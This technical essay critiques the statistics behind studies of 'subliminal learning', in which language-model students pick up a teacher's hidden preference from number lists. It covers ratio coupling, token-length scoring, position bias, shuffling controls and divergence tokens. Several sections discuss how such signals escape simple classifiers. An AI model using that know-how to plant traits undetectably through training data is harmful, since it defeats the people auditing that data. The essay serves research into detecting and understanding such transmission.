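Chauhan and Shah wanted to know whether number prompts affect rare animals more strongly. A line fitted to $\log_{10}\rho$ against $\log_{10}P_0$ for the 56 animals had a slope of −0.545. Its R-squared, the share of the variance that the line accounts for, was 0.699. Taken at face value, this means that an animal's rarity explains most of how strongly a number affects it.

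They argue that this result is largely circular. The logarithm of the ratio is

$$\log \rho = \log P_1 - \log P_0$$

so $\log P_0$ appears on both sides of the regression. Suppose that $P_1$ has nothing to do with $P_0$. An animal with an unusually low baseline will still have an unusually high ratio, simply because the experimenter divided by a small number.

Statisticians call this mathematical coupling, and it is easy to reproduce. Lega, Cattaneo and Costantini (2022), in *How to Test the Association Between Baseline Performance Level*, drew 50 random "before" scores and 50 unrelated "after" scores. The two sets correlated at −0.04, but the "before" scores correlated at −0.67 with the changes. For unrelated scores of equal variance, the expected correlation between "before" scores and changes is $-1/\sqrt{2} \approx -0.71$.

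Chauhan and Shah replaced the ratio with absolute lift. R-squared then fell to 0.093 and the slope to −0.006, with a 95% interval from −0.02 to 0.01. They concluded that the apparent frequency bias is largely an artefact of the ratio and that the link between tokens is largely real.

### What a slope of −0.545 means

The coupling is real, but it makes a definite prediction, which the data don't match. Fit a line to the two probabilities themselves:

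$$\log P_1 = a + b\log P_0$$

Subtracting $\log P_0$ from both sides gives the line for the ratio:

$$\log\rho = a + (b-1)\log P_0$$

The two regressions contain the same information, and their slopes always differ by one. (*Proportional Recovery After Stroke* uses an equivalent identity in a dispute over whether the worst-affected patients recover most.) If the prompted probability is independent of the baseline, $b$ is 0 and the ratio has a slope of −1. If the cue multiplies every animal's probability by the same factor, $b$ is 1 and the ratio has a slope of 0.

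The reported slope of −0.545 lies about halfway between −1 and 0 and corresponds to $b = 0.455$. If one animal is ten times as probable as another before the cue, it is typically $10^{0.455} \approx 2.9$ times as probable afterwards. This compares the two sets of probabilities without putting the baseline on both sides. The reported slope and R-squared also imply a correlation of about 0.79 between $\log P_0$ and $\log P_1$, so the two are far from independent. If the 56 animals are treated as independent cases, the standard error of the slope is about 0.05, which puts both −1 and 0 well outside the plausible range.

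The slope rules out independence between $P_1$ and $P_0$, but R-squared doesn't help settle the question. If the two were independent, the regression on the ratio would have an R-squared of $1/(1+k)$, where $k$ is the variance of $\log P_1$ divided by the variance of $\log P_0$. The reported figures imply that $k$ is about 0.33, which gives an R-squared of 0.75, close to the observed 0.699.

Chauhan and Shah nearly make this point. They note that a constant shift would give a slope of zero, so a negative slope would indicate a genuine bias, with rarer tokens receiving larger shifts. Yet they treat the negative slope as mostly an artefact.

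A general effect of the prompt could produce a slope like this with no link between any number and any animal. Suppose that talk of loving a number flattens the model's distribution, as raising the sampling temperature does:

$$P_1(a) = \frac{P_0(a)^b}{\sum_v P_0(v)^b}$$

Taking logarithms gives a straight line with slope $b$. Rare answers become more likely and common answers less likely, so the experimenter sees ratios in the hundreds for some animals and below one for others. A slope of 0.455 corresponds to dividing all the logits by about 2.2.

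*Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models (2024)* provides some evidence of a related shift. It reports that as a model becomes less confident, its output tends to move closer to the overall token frequencies in text, and it identifies individual neurons that contribute to this. If an odd declaration about a number makes a model less sure of its favourite animal, an animal that is rare as a favourite but common in ordinary text would become a more likely answer. The experimenter could test this by adding each animal's frequency in text to the regression as a second predictor.

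### Absolute lift is not neutral

The low R-squared for absolute lift is weaker evidence than it looks. If a cue triples the probability of every animal, an animal at 0.1% gains 0.2 percentage points and one at 10% gains 20, so lift grows with the baseline. A tendency for rare animals to have larger ratios has the opposite effect, and the two can cancel, leaving a low R-squared.

Here is an invented case in which the baseline determines the whole response. The rule is $P_1 = 0.3\sqrt{P_0}$, with probabilities written as fractions.

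| Baseline | After the cue | Ratio | Absolute lift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.30% | 30 | +0.29 points |
| 0.1% | 0.95% | 9.5 | +0.85 points |
| 1% | 3.0% | 3 | +2.00 points |
| 10% | 9.5% | 0.95 | −0.51 points |

Regressing $\log\rho$ on $\log P_0$ gives a slope of −0.5 and an R-squared of 1, while regressing the lift on $\log P_0$ gives an R-squared of about 0.02. The lift rises and then falls as the baseline increases, so a straight line captures almost none of the relationship. An R-squared of 0.093 is therefore compatible with a strong dependence on frequency.

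Subtraction doesn't remove the coupling in principle either, since $P_1 - P_0$ still contains $P_0$. *Assessing the Relationship between the Baseline Value of a Continuous Variable* (Chiolero, Paradis and colleagues, 2013) explains coupling with this kind of difference. For very rare animals, the subtracted term is too small to matter, but their lifts are mostly tiny too, and the few animals with sizeable probabilities dominate the regression.

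Absolute lift is still worth reporting because it gives a practical measure of how many more replies out of a hundred will name the animal, but it doesn't show whether rare and common animals respond alike.

### Remedies from medical statistics

Medical researchers have argued over this kind of regression for decades. Chiolero and colleagues recall that many trials of blood-pressure drugs appeared to show stronger effects in patients with very high initial pressure, but the pattern disappeared under more appropriate analysis. In stroke recovery, however, Goldsmith, Kitago and colleagues (2022) found real associations between initial impairment and recovery after ruling out coupling, as they report in *Arguments for the biological and predictive relevance of the proportional recovery rule*. A suspicious regression should therefore be checked with a better test, not by changing the measure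 until the slope disappears.

The simplest step is to plot the outcome against the baseline instead of plotting the change. *Revisiting the relationship between baseline risk and risk under treatment* describes the clinical version, called a L'Abbé plot, whose axes show event rates with and without treatment. Logarithmic axes would keep rare animals visible. On those axes, a line parallel to the diagonal would mean the cue multiplies every animal's probability by the same factor, and a flatter line would mean rare animals gain proportionally more.

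Chance effects of the baseline question's wording need separate treatment. If one phrasing happens to make "hawks" unusually improbable, it lowers the baseline and so inflates the ratio. Chauhan and Shah used one fixed question.

Measuring the baseline independently removes this connection. The experimenter could compute the ratios on half of the phrasings and use the average $\log P_0$ from the other half as the predictor. Chiolero and colleagues warn that the estimated slope will then be biased towards zero, because the second baseline has its own random error. Averaging over many phrasings makes this bias small.

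Another remedy, Blomqvist's method, corrects the slope directly. If $e$ is the share of the baseline's variance that comes from measurement error, then

$$\text{corrected slope} = \frac{\text{observed slope} + e}{1 - e}$$

If accidents of wording made up 10% of the variance, the slope of −0.545 would become −0.49, and at 20% it would become −0.43. It would reach zero only if 54.5% of the variation between animals came from the one phrasing. That seems like a lot, although nobody appears to have measured the share in this model.

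*Modeling the Role of Baseline Risk and Additional Study‐Level Covariates in Meta‐Analysis* (Tran and Guolo, 2025) describes a fuller version for clinical trials. It relates the log-odds in treated groups to the log-odds in control groups and models the measurement error in both. This approach would also suit sampled answers from language models, because each rate is estimated from a finite number of answers.

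Goldsmith and colleagues prefer to consider the variance ratio $k$ alongside the correlation between baseline and outcome. Under pure coupling, or with equal measurement error on both occasions, the spread of the scores stays the same and $k$ is 1. Here $k$ is about a third, so the animals' log-probabilities are less spread out after the cue.

A change in spread can also have uninteresting causes, such as a change in the amount of measurement error (Lega and colleagues) or a ceiling on the scale (Goldsmith and colleagues). A ceiling on probability probably isn't responsible here, because the log-odds scale has no ceiling and Chauhan and Shah's regression with log-odds shifts has almost the same R-squared, 0.702. Choosing the best number for each animal might be partly responsible. If the log-probabilities of rare animals vary more from number to number, their best results will be higher for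 that reason alone.

Number prompts may still have specific effects, which could account for some of the 30% of the variance in $\log\rho$ that the line leaves unexplained. But to conclude that "hawks" has a special link, an experimenter would need to show that its 450-fold rise exceeds what the line predicts for an animal with the same baseline.

### Frequency in comparisons between numbers

The dispute about circularity mostly concerns comparisons between animals, because the baseline cancels out of the pairing term. But frequency can return in a subtler way if some numbers flatten the distribution more than others. Suppose that

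$$\log P(a \mid n) = c_n + b_n \log P_0(a)$$

where $c_n$ and $b_n$ belong to the number and nothing belongs to the pair. Subtracting the row and column averages leaves

$$\gamma_{an} = (b_n - \bar b)\left(\log P_0(a) - \overline{\log P_0}\right)$$

Suppose $b$ is 0.40 for 087 and 0.50 on average, and the log-baseline of "owl" is 2.3 below the average animal's, a factor of ten. The pairing term is then $(-0.10)(-2.3) = 0.23$, which appears as a 26% rise specific to owls, although 087 would produce the same rise for any equally rare animal. The experimenter can remove this effect by fitting a line across the animals for each number and measuring how far "owl" lies above it. A rougher method is to compare "owl" with animals of similar baseline probability.

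The choice of measure also affects whether pairing effects appear. If 512 doubles every animal's probability and 087 triples it, there are no pairing effects on the log scale. In absolute lift, however, 087 has an advantage of 0.1 points for an animal at 0.1% and 10 points for one at 10%, which looks like a special affinity with common animals. *Interpretation of interaction (2007)* calls an interaction removable if some transformation of the outcome makes it vanish. If 087 makes "owl" more probable than 512 does but makes "cat" less probable, this reversal is not removable, because no change of scale can make the effect uniform. Flattening could still cause a reversal, since it raises the probability of rare answers and lowers that of common ones, so testing a reversal also requires the comparison with equally rare animals.

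### Rare answers after training

The same problem affects tests of trained students. Van der Weijden and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B on numbers from teachers that loved particular politicians as well as animals. The control student named Trump in about 0.06% of its answers and the student of the Trump-loving teacher in about 78%. This is a ratio of 1,300, an absolute lift of 78 points and, as they report, a log-odds ratio of about 8.6. (A log-odds ratio is the log-odds shift between two groups, here the two students.)

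The effect is enormous by any of these measures, but very different results could produce the same 8.6. Examples are a rise from one answer in a million to about one in 200, which nobody would notice in use, and a rise from 50% to 99.98%. Van der Weijden and colleagues caution that the size of the measure depends heavily on the baseline rate, and that an answer the control student already gives frequently has little room to increase. The log-odds scale has no upper limit, but the 5,000 answers they sampled per condition can hardly distinguish 99.98% from 100%.

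Rare answers also make the log-odds ratio imprecise. In 5,000 answers, a rate of 0.06% is three mentions. Tran and Guolo give the standard error of a log-odds from $y$ events in $n$ trials as

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{y} + \frac{1}{n-y}}$$

With three mentions, the standard error of the log odds is 0.58, so a 95% interval from counting error alone would extend from about a third of the estimated odds to about three times them. For the trait student's 78%, the standard error is only 0.03. If the control student never mentioned the target, the log-odds ratio would be infinite. A common correction adds 0.5 to each count, but the size of the reported ratio then depends largely on that correction.

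The result for Trump holds on any scale because 78% is far above 0.06%, but these distortions matter more for rankings. Van der Weijden and colleagues find a significantly larger effect for politicians than for animals, measured by log-odds ratios. If the politicians started from lower rates, some of that difference may reflect their rarity as answers. Plotting each trait student's log-odds against those of its control student would help separate the influence of starting rates from a real difference between the categories.

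Refusals can shift the baseline too. The original Qwen model and the control student refused about 20–25% of the questions about politicians, while the trait students refused less often. If a student stopped refusing and named everyone in the same proportions as before, each name would appear at most a third more often. That increase is far too small to explain a ratio of 1,300, but it could account for a small positive result.

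### Numbers split into several tokens

Frequency distorts the score of the animal. When the experiment runs the other way, with an animal in the prompt and a number as the scored answer, the length of the number causes a similar problem. For Qwen models, which split "087" into three tokens, Velmurugan scores it by adding the log-probability of each digit given the digits before it:

$$S(087 \mid x) = \log p(0 \mid x) + \log p(8 \mid x, 0) + \log p(7 \mid x, 0, 8)$$

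The score of "087" is the logarithm of the probability that the model writes those three digits in that order. Every extra digit adds a negative term, so long numbers tend to score lower than short ones. A shorter number can never score below a longer one that begins with it. For example, the score of "0" is the logarithm of the probability that the reply continues with a 0, which includes every reply that continues with 087.

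Dividing the summed log-probability by the number of tokens tends to overcorrect for length. After "My favorite animal is the", a first digit is very unlikely, but a second digit after the first is much less surprising. Suppose the first digit has a log-probability of −12 and each later digit has −2.3, which is a one in ten chance. A one-digit number then scores −12 by either method, while a three-digit number scores −16.6 by the sum and −5.5 by the average. The three-digit number is therefore at a disadvantage under the sum but has a large advantage under the average.

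*Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2025) reports both problems in ordinary text classification. When Llama 3.1 8B sorted texts from a Yahoo dataset into topics, the full probability favoured short labels such as "Health" and "Sports". Averaging favoured "Business & Finance", because "Finance" is almost certain to follow "Business &".

Scoring only the first token avoids the issue of length, but it gives the same score to all answers that share a first token, such as the 100 three-digit strings that would begin with 0. Animal names can have this problem too, since the first token of a long name may also begin other words. Searching the full reply for a name can also confuse answers, because a search for "dragon" will find "dragonfly", and both are among the ten animals in van der Weijden and colleagues' replication.

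To see what these choices do to the link between numbers and animals, Velmurugan repeated the two-way correlation test from Llama in two small models, Qwen3 0.6B and Qwen3 1.7B. The averages over animals were:

| How the number is scored | Qwen3 0.6B | Qwen3 1.7B |
|---|---|---|
| Sum, all lengths together | −0.098 | −0.162 |
| Per-token mean, all lengths together | +0.097 | +0.233 |
| Standardized within each length | −0.049 | −0.032 |

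The positive result in the middle row comes entirely from differences between one-, two- and three-digit numbers. Taken alone, that row would suggest that numbers and animals are linked in both directions, about twice as strongly in the larger model as in Llama 3.1 8B, where the correlation was 0.11. Standardizing subtracts the average score for each length and divides by that length's standard deviation, so only comparisons between numbers of equal length remain. Within one length, using the sum or the mean makes no difference, because the mean divides every score by the same number.

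### How the sign reverses

The law of total covariance shows where the positive correlation comes from. Write $X$ for the number's score, $Y$ for the animal's score and $w$ for the number's length:

$$\operatorname{Cov}(X,Y) = \mathbb{E}_w\left[\operatorname{Cov}(X,Y \mid w)\right] + \operatorname{Cov}_w\left(\mathbb{E}[X \mid w],\, \mathbb{E}[Y \mid w]\right)$$

The first term is the average covariance among numbers of the same length. The second term depends only on the average score for each length. Switching from the sum to the mean can reverse the order of those averages, which also reverses the sign of the second term.

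Six numbers are enough to demonstrate this (the scores are invented):

| Number | Tokens | Sum | Per-token mean | Animal's log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | −11 | −11 | −5.0 |
| 7 | 1 | −12 | −12 | −5.2 |
| 9 | 1 | −13 | −13 | −4.8 |
| 087 | 3 | −15 | −5 | −4.0 |
| 412 | 3 | −16.5 | −5.5 | −4.2 |
| 935 | 3 | −18 | −6 | −3.8 |

Among the one-digit numbers, the correlation between the number's score and the animal's is −0.5. It is also −0.5 among the three-digit numbers. But the animal scores higher after every three-digit number than after any one-digit number, and this difference dominates once the groups are combined:

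| | Within lengths | Between lengths | Total covariance | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | −0.083 | −1.125 | −1.208 | −0.93 |
| Per-token mean | −0.050 | +1.625 | +1.575 | +0.90 |

The model's probabilities are the same in both rows. Only the divisor has changed.

The signs in Velmurugan's results suggest that longer numbers also went with higher animal scores in the two Qwen models. If so, length is one more general effect of the cue, and random control numbers should have as many digits as the number being tested. Velmurugan recommends fixing the length, reporting results separately for each length, or including length in the statistical model.

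Subtracting each number's score under a neutral prompt does not remove the need to control for length. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense tried a similar correction, dividing each label's probability by its probability after an uninformative input such as "N/A". When they used full probabilities without adjusting for length, Llama 3.1 8B's average classification score (F1, where 100 is perfect) fell from 54.2 to 15.4. When they averaged over tokens before dividing, it rose to 63.5. That combination may be useful for answers that have to differ in length, but three-digit numbers can be compared with each other directly.

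Restricting Velmurugan's test to the 1,000 three-digit strings gives correlations of −0.050 and −0.048, so neither Qwen model shows the weak positive link found in Llama. The way they split numbers into tokens may not be the reason, because these models also differ from Llama in size and training. A few pairs could also be strongly linked even though the average correlation is near zero. A single number five standard deviations above the rest on both scores would add only about 0.025 to a correlation over 1,000 numbers.

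## Repetition and position in prompts and training data

### Three mentions of one number

Velmurugan's number prompt mentions 087 three times. The first sentence states that the model loves 087, the second that it thinks about 087 "all the time", and the third that 087 is its favourite number. An experimenter who compares this prompt with an empty one changes how often the number appears, how strong the language is and which number is used, all in one step. Chauhan and Shah used only "you love $n$", which mentions the number once, but they also used a different model, so comparing the two studies can't show what the extra mentions add.

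Pronouns offer an easy way to separate mentions from emphasis:

| | Plain | Emphatic |
|---|---|---|
| One mention | "You love 087." | "You love 087. You think about it all the time. It is your favourite number." |
| Three mentions | "You love 087. You love 087. You love 087." | "You love 087. You think about 087 all the time. 087 is your favourite number." |

The plain prompt with three mentions is strange text, and its strangeness might disturb the answer by itself. For this reason the experimenter should put many random numbers through all four prompts and compute $D$, the advantage of 087 over the average random number, for each prompt. Here are some invented shifts in the log-probability of "owl", measured from the no-cue baseline:

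| | One mention | Three mentions |
|---|---|---|
| 087 | 0.9 | 1.9 |
| Average random number | 0.6 | 1.5 |
| Advantage of 087 | 0.3 | 0.4 |

Two more mentions of 087 make "owl" 2.7 times as likely ($e^{1.0}$), but most of this apparent dose-response effect comes from salience. Repeating random numbers adds 0.9, so only 0.1 of the extra 1.0 is specific to 087. If each mention had the same specific effect, $D$ would have tripled to 0.9. As before, the experimenter would also subtract the same advantage for other animals.

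The template and the question about animals also both contain the word "favorite". The model might be answering partly by continuing the template's talk of favorites, so some test questions should avoid the word (for example, "Which animal do you like best?").

### The place of the cue

Velmurugan always put the cue in the system prompt. Moving it into the user's message would bring it closer to the answer and change the role of the speaker. Being closer could strengthen or weaken the cue's effect. Recent text often influences the next token more, but early text can gain influence because every later token can draw on it.

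Four layouts separate the effect of the cue's role from the effect of its distance from the question. The cue goes in the system prompt or the user's message, and a neutral paragraph comes either before the cue or between the cue and the question. Every layout contains the same words, so total length stays fixed. With the four wordings above, this makes 16 prompts per number. Testing 087 and a hundred random numbers with 25 phrasings of the question takes 40,400 runs, each of which scores all the animals. This is feasible, since Boix-Adsera and Tessler ran 12,000 random prompts for each pairing of cue type and question in each model.

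Their experiment on the choice between 5 and 7 is also the nearest thing to a measurement of cue placement, because they fitted a separate effect for each animal in each position of the list:

$$\hat\ell(s) = \beta_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{10} \beta_i(s_i)$$

Here $\hat\ell$ is the predicted log-odds of one answer against the other, and $\beta_i(s_i)$ is the effect of animal $s_i$ in position $i$. The same animal can therefore have a larger effect at the end of the list than at the start. Across the models, cues and questions tested, such sums typically predicted about three quarters of the variation between new prompts. However, the lists in the main experiments never repeated an animal, so these coefficients don't measure the effect of a second or third mention.

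Zur and colleagues report no tests of repetition, placement or answer order for the number-prompt experiment, and Velmurugan's prompts held all three fixed. It is not known whether a single mention of 087 in the user's message would still make the model favour owls.

### Rotating the answers

The open question "What is your favorite animal?" has no list of options whose order could affect the answer. A closed question, such as "Which do you prefer, owls or eagles?", gives rare animals a measurable probability, but it also introduces a bias, because language models often favour an option for its place in the list.

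The direction of this bias differs between models. In tests with four options, *SCOPE* (2025) found that ChatGPT models, LLaMA models and Gemini 1.5 Flash chose the first option most often, while Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Pro tended to choose the last. These models are old, but position bias persists. *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* (2026) examined where models put the correct answer when they write multiple-choice questions. Nearly all of them put it at option D too rarely, and when the researchers removed the letters, the correct answers moved towards the first position.

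The size of the bias also depends on the questions. *One Bias After Another* (2026) measured how much the position of the correct option affected the accuracy of reward models, which score other models' answers during training. For one small model, the standard deviation across positions was 17.2 percentage points on mathematics problems and 1.4 on general-knowledge questions. A model that passed a test for order bias on one set of questions could therefore fail it on another, so an experimenter should measure the bias on the animal questions.

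A model may also favour or avoid an option because of its letter. *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2025) moved the correct answer through positions A to D and found that some models avoided D, but acknowledged that this design can't separate avoiding the letter from avoiding the last position. *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (2023) separated the two effects by randomising the order of the options and the assignment of letters independently. When the researchers replaced the label B with I, which often begins English sentences, small models that had favoured A switched to I. When the labels were letters of similar frequency, the letter bias decreased somewhat but the order bias grew.

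A simple model shows what rotation achieves. Suppose that the score of animal $a$ in position $p$ with letter $l$ is

$$\theta_a + \pi_p + \lambda_l$$

where $\theta$ is the preference for the animal, $\pi$ the pull of the position and $\lambda$ the pull of the letter. With four animals, four prompts are enough to put each animal in each position once and under each letter once:

| Prompt | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
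|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A: owl | B: eagle | C: cat | D: dog |
| 2 | C: eagle | D: owl | A: dog | B: cat |
| 3 | D: cat | C: dog | B: owl | A: eagle |
| 4 | B: dog | A: cat | D: eagle | C: owl |

Averaging the log-probabilities over these prompts makes positions and letters contribute equally to every animal's average, so any remaining differences are differences in $\theta$. This assumes that the three parts are additive. If listing the owl next to the eagle raises the owl's log-probability, the experimenter needs more of the 24 possible orders.

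Averaging percentages instead of log-odds can hide a real preference. Suppose a model slightly prefers owls to eagles, by 0.5 in log-odds, but being listed first adds 4 to either animal's log-odds. The model then picks the owl 98.9% of the time when it comes first and 2.9% when it comes second. The average, 50.9%, looks like indifference, but without order bias the model would pick the owl 62% of the time. *Self-Recognition in Language Models* (2024) warns that when position decides the choice, averaging over orders leaves a result at chance. Averaging the log-odds from the two orders, 4.5 and −3.5, recovers the 0.5 exactly.

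Comparing cues removes some of the position bias, even without rotating the options. Boix-Adsera and Tessler always named 5 before 7, but a constant bias towards the first option adds the same amount after every list of animals, so it cancels when they compare two lists. It wouldn't cancel if the cue changed the bias. "You love the number 1" could plausibly draw a model towards option 1, whichever animal is listed there, and random control numbers would not reveal this because they don't also refer to option 1.

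### Mentioning owls without loving them

A prompt can mention something repeatedly and emphatically without expressing any liking for it. For example, "You hate 087. You think about 087 all the time" mentions 087 as often as the same prompt with "love" does, so using it would show whether the mentions alone make a difference.

*Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) tried this with teachers prompted to love, think about or hate a trait, and trained students on the numbers the teachers wrote. Students of owl-loving teachers named the owl as their favourite in 9% of answers, and students of owl-hating teachers in 0%. For the colour crimson, the figures were 65% and 3%. The students therefore picked up the teacher's attitude as well as the topic.

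Yet students whose teachers hated the trait gave it a higher log-probability than the original model did. In any study that scores students by log-probability alone, a small rise might therefore mean only that the teacher's prompt mentioned owls. A teacher that hates owls would make a good extra control.

### How often the teacher writes its numbers

If token entanglement explains subliminal learning, an owl-loving teacher should write the owl's entangled numbers unusually often. Zur and colleagues looked for this in the number lists from the original experiments. For each animal, they divided the frequency of its entangled numbers in its own teacher's lists by their frequency in the other teachers' lists. This frequency ratio was clearly above one for most animals. When they compared every animal's numbers with every teacher's lists, the matching pairs mostly stood out, so the counts could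 often reveal which animal a teacher loved.

Dividing by the other teachers' counts is a good choice because it corrects for numbers that every teacher produces often. The method failed for the elephant, and Zur and colleagues note that the failures coincide with animals for which subliminal learning itself works poorly. Van der Weijden and colleagues later found that Qwen students trained on numbers from an elephant-loving teacher named elephants less often than control students did, which fits that pattern.

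Zur and colleagues take the enrichment as confirmation that entangled tokens carry the signal, but the counts don't establish this. The owl prompt might raise the frequency of 087 and also leave some other trace in the lists, and the student might learn from that trace instead. Testing this requires removing the enriched numbers and training a new student.

Zur and colleagues' sampling test comes closer to this. Ordinary sampling sometimes produces improbable tokens, so they let the teacher draw only from tokens with a probability above 5%. With this restriction, the success rate of owl transmission in GPT-4.1 nano fell from 60% to about 28%.

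The size of this fall depends on how often a control student says "owl". If the control rate were 10%, the part due to the teacher would have fallen from 50 points to 18, by almost two thirds instead of about half. More importantly, the 5% threshold also removes many numbers that aren't entangled. If the teacher chose evenly among a thousand single-token numbers, each would have a probability of 0.1%, fifty times too low to pass. The remaining lists are more repetitive because they are built from the teacher's most predictable choices, and students might learn less from repetitive lists whatever the animal.

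A more specific test would delete the owl's entangled numbers from one copy of the data and equally common numbers with no link to owls from another. If only the first deletion weakened transmission, that would be good evidence for entanglement. The 28% that remained after thresholding already shows that rare tokens can't be the only route, as Zur and colleagues also say.

### What a weak classifier can miss

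Van der Weijden and colleagues compared the number lists of a panda-loving Qwen teacher with those of an ordinary one and found the same peaks in both, mostly at numbers with consecutive digits such as 123 and 678. They then trained a logistic regression, a simple classifier, to tell which teacher had written a given list. It reached an AUC of 0.53, meaning that it scored a random panda list above a random control list 53% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. They concluded that the two distributions are not meaningfully separable and that no specific number causes the preference.

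But the panda students did acquire the preference, somewhat more strongly than in the original study. The student and its control differed only in the lists they trained on, so some difference between the lists must explain the preference.

A rare difference can easily escape a classifier that looks at one list at a time. Suppose that some number appears in 1% of control lists and 3% of panda lists, and that nothing else differs. The best possible classifier would use that number, and its AUC would be

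$$0.5 + \frac{0.03 - 0.01}{2} = 0.51$$

In 10,000 lists from each teacher, however, the number would appear in about 300 panda lists and 100 control lists. The difference of 200 is about ten times its standard error. A student trains on all 10,000 lists, so it is exposed to a difference that is nearly invisible in any one of them. Zur and colleagues' ratios also come from whole datasets, so a threefold enrichment is compatible with an AUC close to 0.5.

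A faint difference spread over every list gives a similar result. If the classifier's scores follow two overlapping normal curves, an AUC of 0.53 means that the average panda list scores about 0.11 standard deviations higher than the average control list. Averaging the scores of 1,000 independent lists from the same teacher reduces the noise by a factor of about 32, so the AUC for batches of that size would be about 0.99.

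A classifier that only counts numbers can't detect a difference in their order. The weak result is therefore evidence against a common, easily spotted panda number, but it doesn't rule out a sparse signal or a signal in the sequence, and it covers only one animal. Training the same classifier on two separate batches from the ordinary teacher would show how far the AUC can differ from 0.50 when there is no real difference to detect.

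### Shuffled numbers

The original study by Cloud and colleagues tested whether the order of the numbers matters. A commenter on the LessWrong version of Zur and colleagues' post quoted the study's description of the test. The researchers shuffled the numbers within each of the teacher's replies in one condition and across all replies in another. They reported that this drastically reduced transmission, which they took as a sign that most of the effect comes from sequences rather than specific numbers. The commenter confirmed with Cloud that the shuffling moved whole numbers, so "12, 43, 55" could become "43, 55, 12" but not "21, 54, 35".

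Shuffling numbers across replies doesn't change how often each number appears. Tang and colleagues report that this shuffle sharply reduced transfer in GPT-4.1 nano, and that Schrodi and colleagues (2026) found the same in Qwen and Gemma models. If the student had learned its preference for owls from the frequency of 087 alone, the shuffle should have made no difference.

Shuffling numbers across replies breaks the link between request and reply as well as the order within the reply. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) prints a reply from an owl-loving Gemma teacher that was asked to continue the list 988, 86, 218, 192, 483. The reply consists of those same five numbers, each used twice in a changing order. After the shuffle, a student would see this request followed by ten unrelated numbers.

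| Training data | Overall frequencies | Numbers that occur together | Order | Link to the request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original replies | Kept | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| Shuffled within replies | Kept | Kept | Lost | Partly kept |
| Shuffled across replies | Kept | Lost | Lost | Lost |

A student apparently learns more from a teacher's reply when it is trained with the full request. Tang and colleagues removed the example numbers from the student's training requests but left the teacher's replies unchanged. Averaged over 102 teachers that preferred dogs, transfer after ten passes through the data fell from 28 percentage points to 13. The removed numbers were random, and the control student's requests had contained them too, so they carried no information about dogs.

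### Numbers drawn from the teacher's frequencies

Tang and colleagues also ran a test that seems to contradict the shuffling result. They took the first number from each of a biased teacher's replies and counted how often each number occurred. Then they took replies from the original model and replaced every number with an independent draw from those counts. The new lists reflected which numbers the teacher most often put first, but not the sequences in its replies.

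In three variants of Pythia-160M, a small base model, students of these artificial lists kept 40% to 92% of the transfer. For dogs in the standard version, the student's probability of "dog" was 73.0% after the teacher's real lists, 45.9% after the artificial ones and 1.1% for the control student, so the share kept was

$$\frac{45.9 - 1.1}{73.0 - 1.1} \approx 62\%$$

Transfer depended on which numbers were favoured. When the researchers kept the shape of the distribution but reassigned the high frequencies to other numbers with the same number of digits, transfer fell close to the control level in five of six comparisons. This is good evidence that frequencies alone *can* transmit a preference.

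However, the teachers behind that 62% wrote very short replies, averaging only 1.0 to 1.2 numbers. A list of one number has no internal order to lose, and the artificial replies contained about ten numbers, which gave the student many more draws from the biased distribution. When Tang and colleagues cut the artificial replies to one number, the share kept fell to 29%. For twelve teachers that wrote longer replies, the artificial replies kept only 11% on average, although they kept about half at two slightly earlier stages of the model's original training. In four versions of OLMo-1B, a larger model, the share ranged from 5% to 36%.

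The disagreement with the shuffling result is therefore smaller than it appears. Frequencies seem to carry much of the signal in a small model whose teachers write one number at a time, and less of it in other settings. Tang and colleagues suggest that the balance between frequencies and sequences varies across models.

In these experiments, transfer grew when the artificial replies contained three biased numbers instead of one, but ten brought no consistent further gain. One biased number followed by the original model's ordinary numbers produced less transfer than the same biased number on its own. Transfer therefore depends on the share of biased numbers in a reply as well as their count, so a fair comparison between datasets should match both.

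### Divergence tokens

According to *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026), Schrodi and colleagues found that subliminal learning persisted even when training used only tokens that are not entangled with the animal. They traced it instead to divergence tokens, the few positions where teachers with different biases would predict different next tokens.

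To find such a position, the researcher gives the same partial list to several teachers. Suppose that after "483, 218," the owl-loving teacher's most probable next number is 192 and the cat-loving teacher's is 86. The number that follows is then a divergence token. If all the teachers would continue with 192, then 192 isn't one. Whether a number is a divergence token depends on the numbers before it, so 192 can be one in one list and not in another.

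The training loss shows why these positions could matter so much. At a given context $c$, the average push on the student's weights from owl data differs from the push from control data by

$$\sum_v \left[p_{\text{owl}}(v \mid c) - p_{\text{control}}(v \mid c)\right] \nabla_\theta \log p_{\text{student}}(v \mid c)$$

A context can contribute to a preference for owls only where the two teachers give at least one token different probabilities. Two teachers can have the same most probable token and still differ slightly in their other probabilities, so many small differences at ordinary positions could also add up.

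This account fits the shuffling result, because moving a number to another list takes it out of the context where the teachers disagreed about it. It also fits a classifier that finds almost nothing, if most positions in a list carry no useful difference. One can test the account by leaving divergence tokens out of the loss, so that the student still reads them but isn't trained to predict them. *Subliminal Transfer of Positional Biases in Language Models* did this in Qwen2.5 7B for a different trait, a preference for one answer letter. The student's shift towards that letter shrank fourfold, to within the noise. The proper control leaves out the same number of ordinary tokens, because training on fewer tokens could itself weaken transfer.

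Divergence tokens and entangled numbers are compatible in principle, since an entangled number might often appear at a divergence position. But Blank and colleagues report that transfer survives without the entangled tokens, and if so, the student can't depend on them. Chauhan and Shah add that Schrodi and colleagues found the effect fragile when they paraphrased the prompts, which also suggests that context matters, not just the numbers.

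### Shorter numbers transmit more

Van der Weijden and colleagues trained Qwen students on lists of numbers drawn from 0 to 9, from 10 to 99 and from 0 to 999, with all other settings the same. The log-odds ratio between the trait student and the control student rose as the numbers got shorter for every animal except the panda. They had expected the opposite, reasoning that a teacher restricted to small numbers would have less room to encode a preference.

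One suggested explanation is that a smaller set of numbers concentrates the signal. Rough arithmetic supports this. In 10,000 replies of ten numbers each, each number appears about 10,000 times if only single digits are allowed, but about 100 times if any number below 1,000 is allowed. If the teacher has a slight bias towards certain continuations, the student's training data therefore repeats each of them far more often when the set is smaller. But contexts also repeat more often, so the divergence account predicts the same result, and the experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations.

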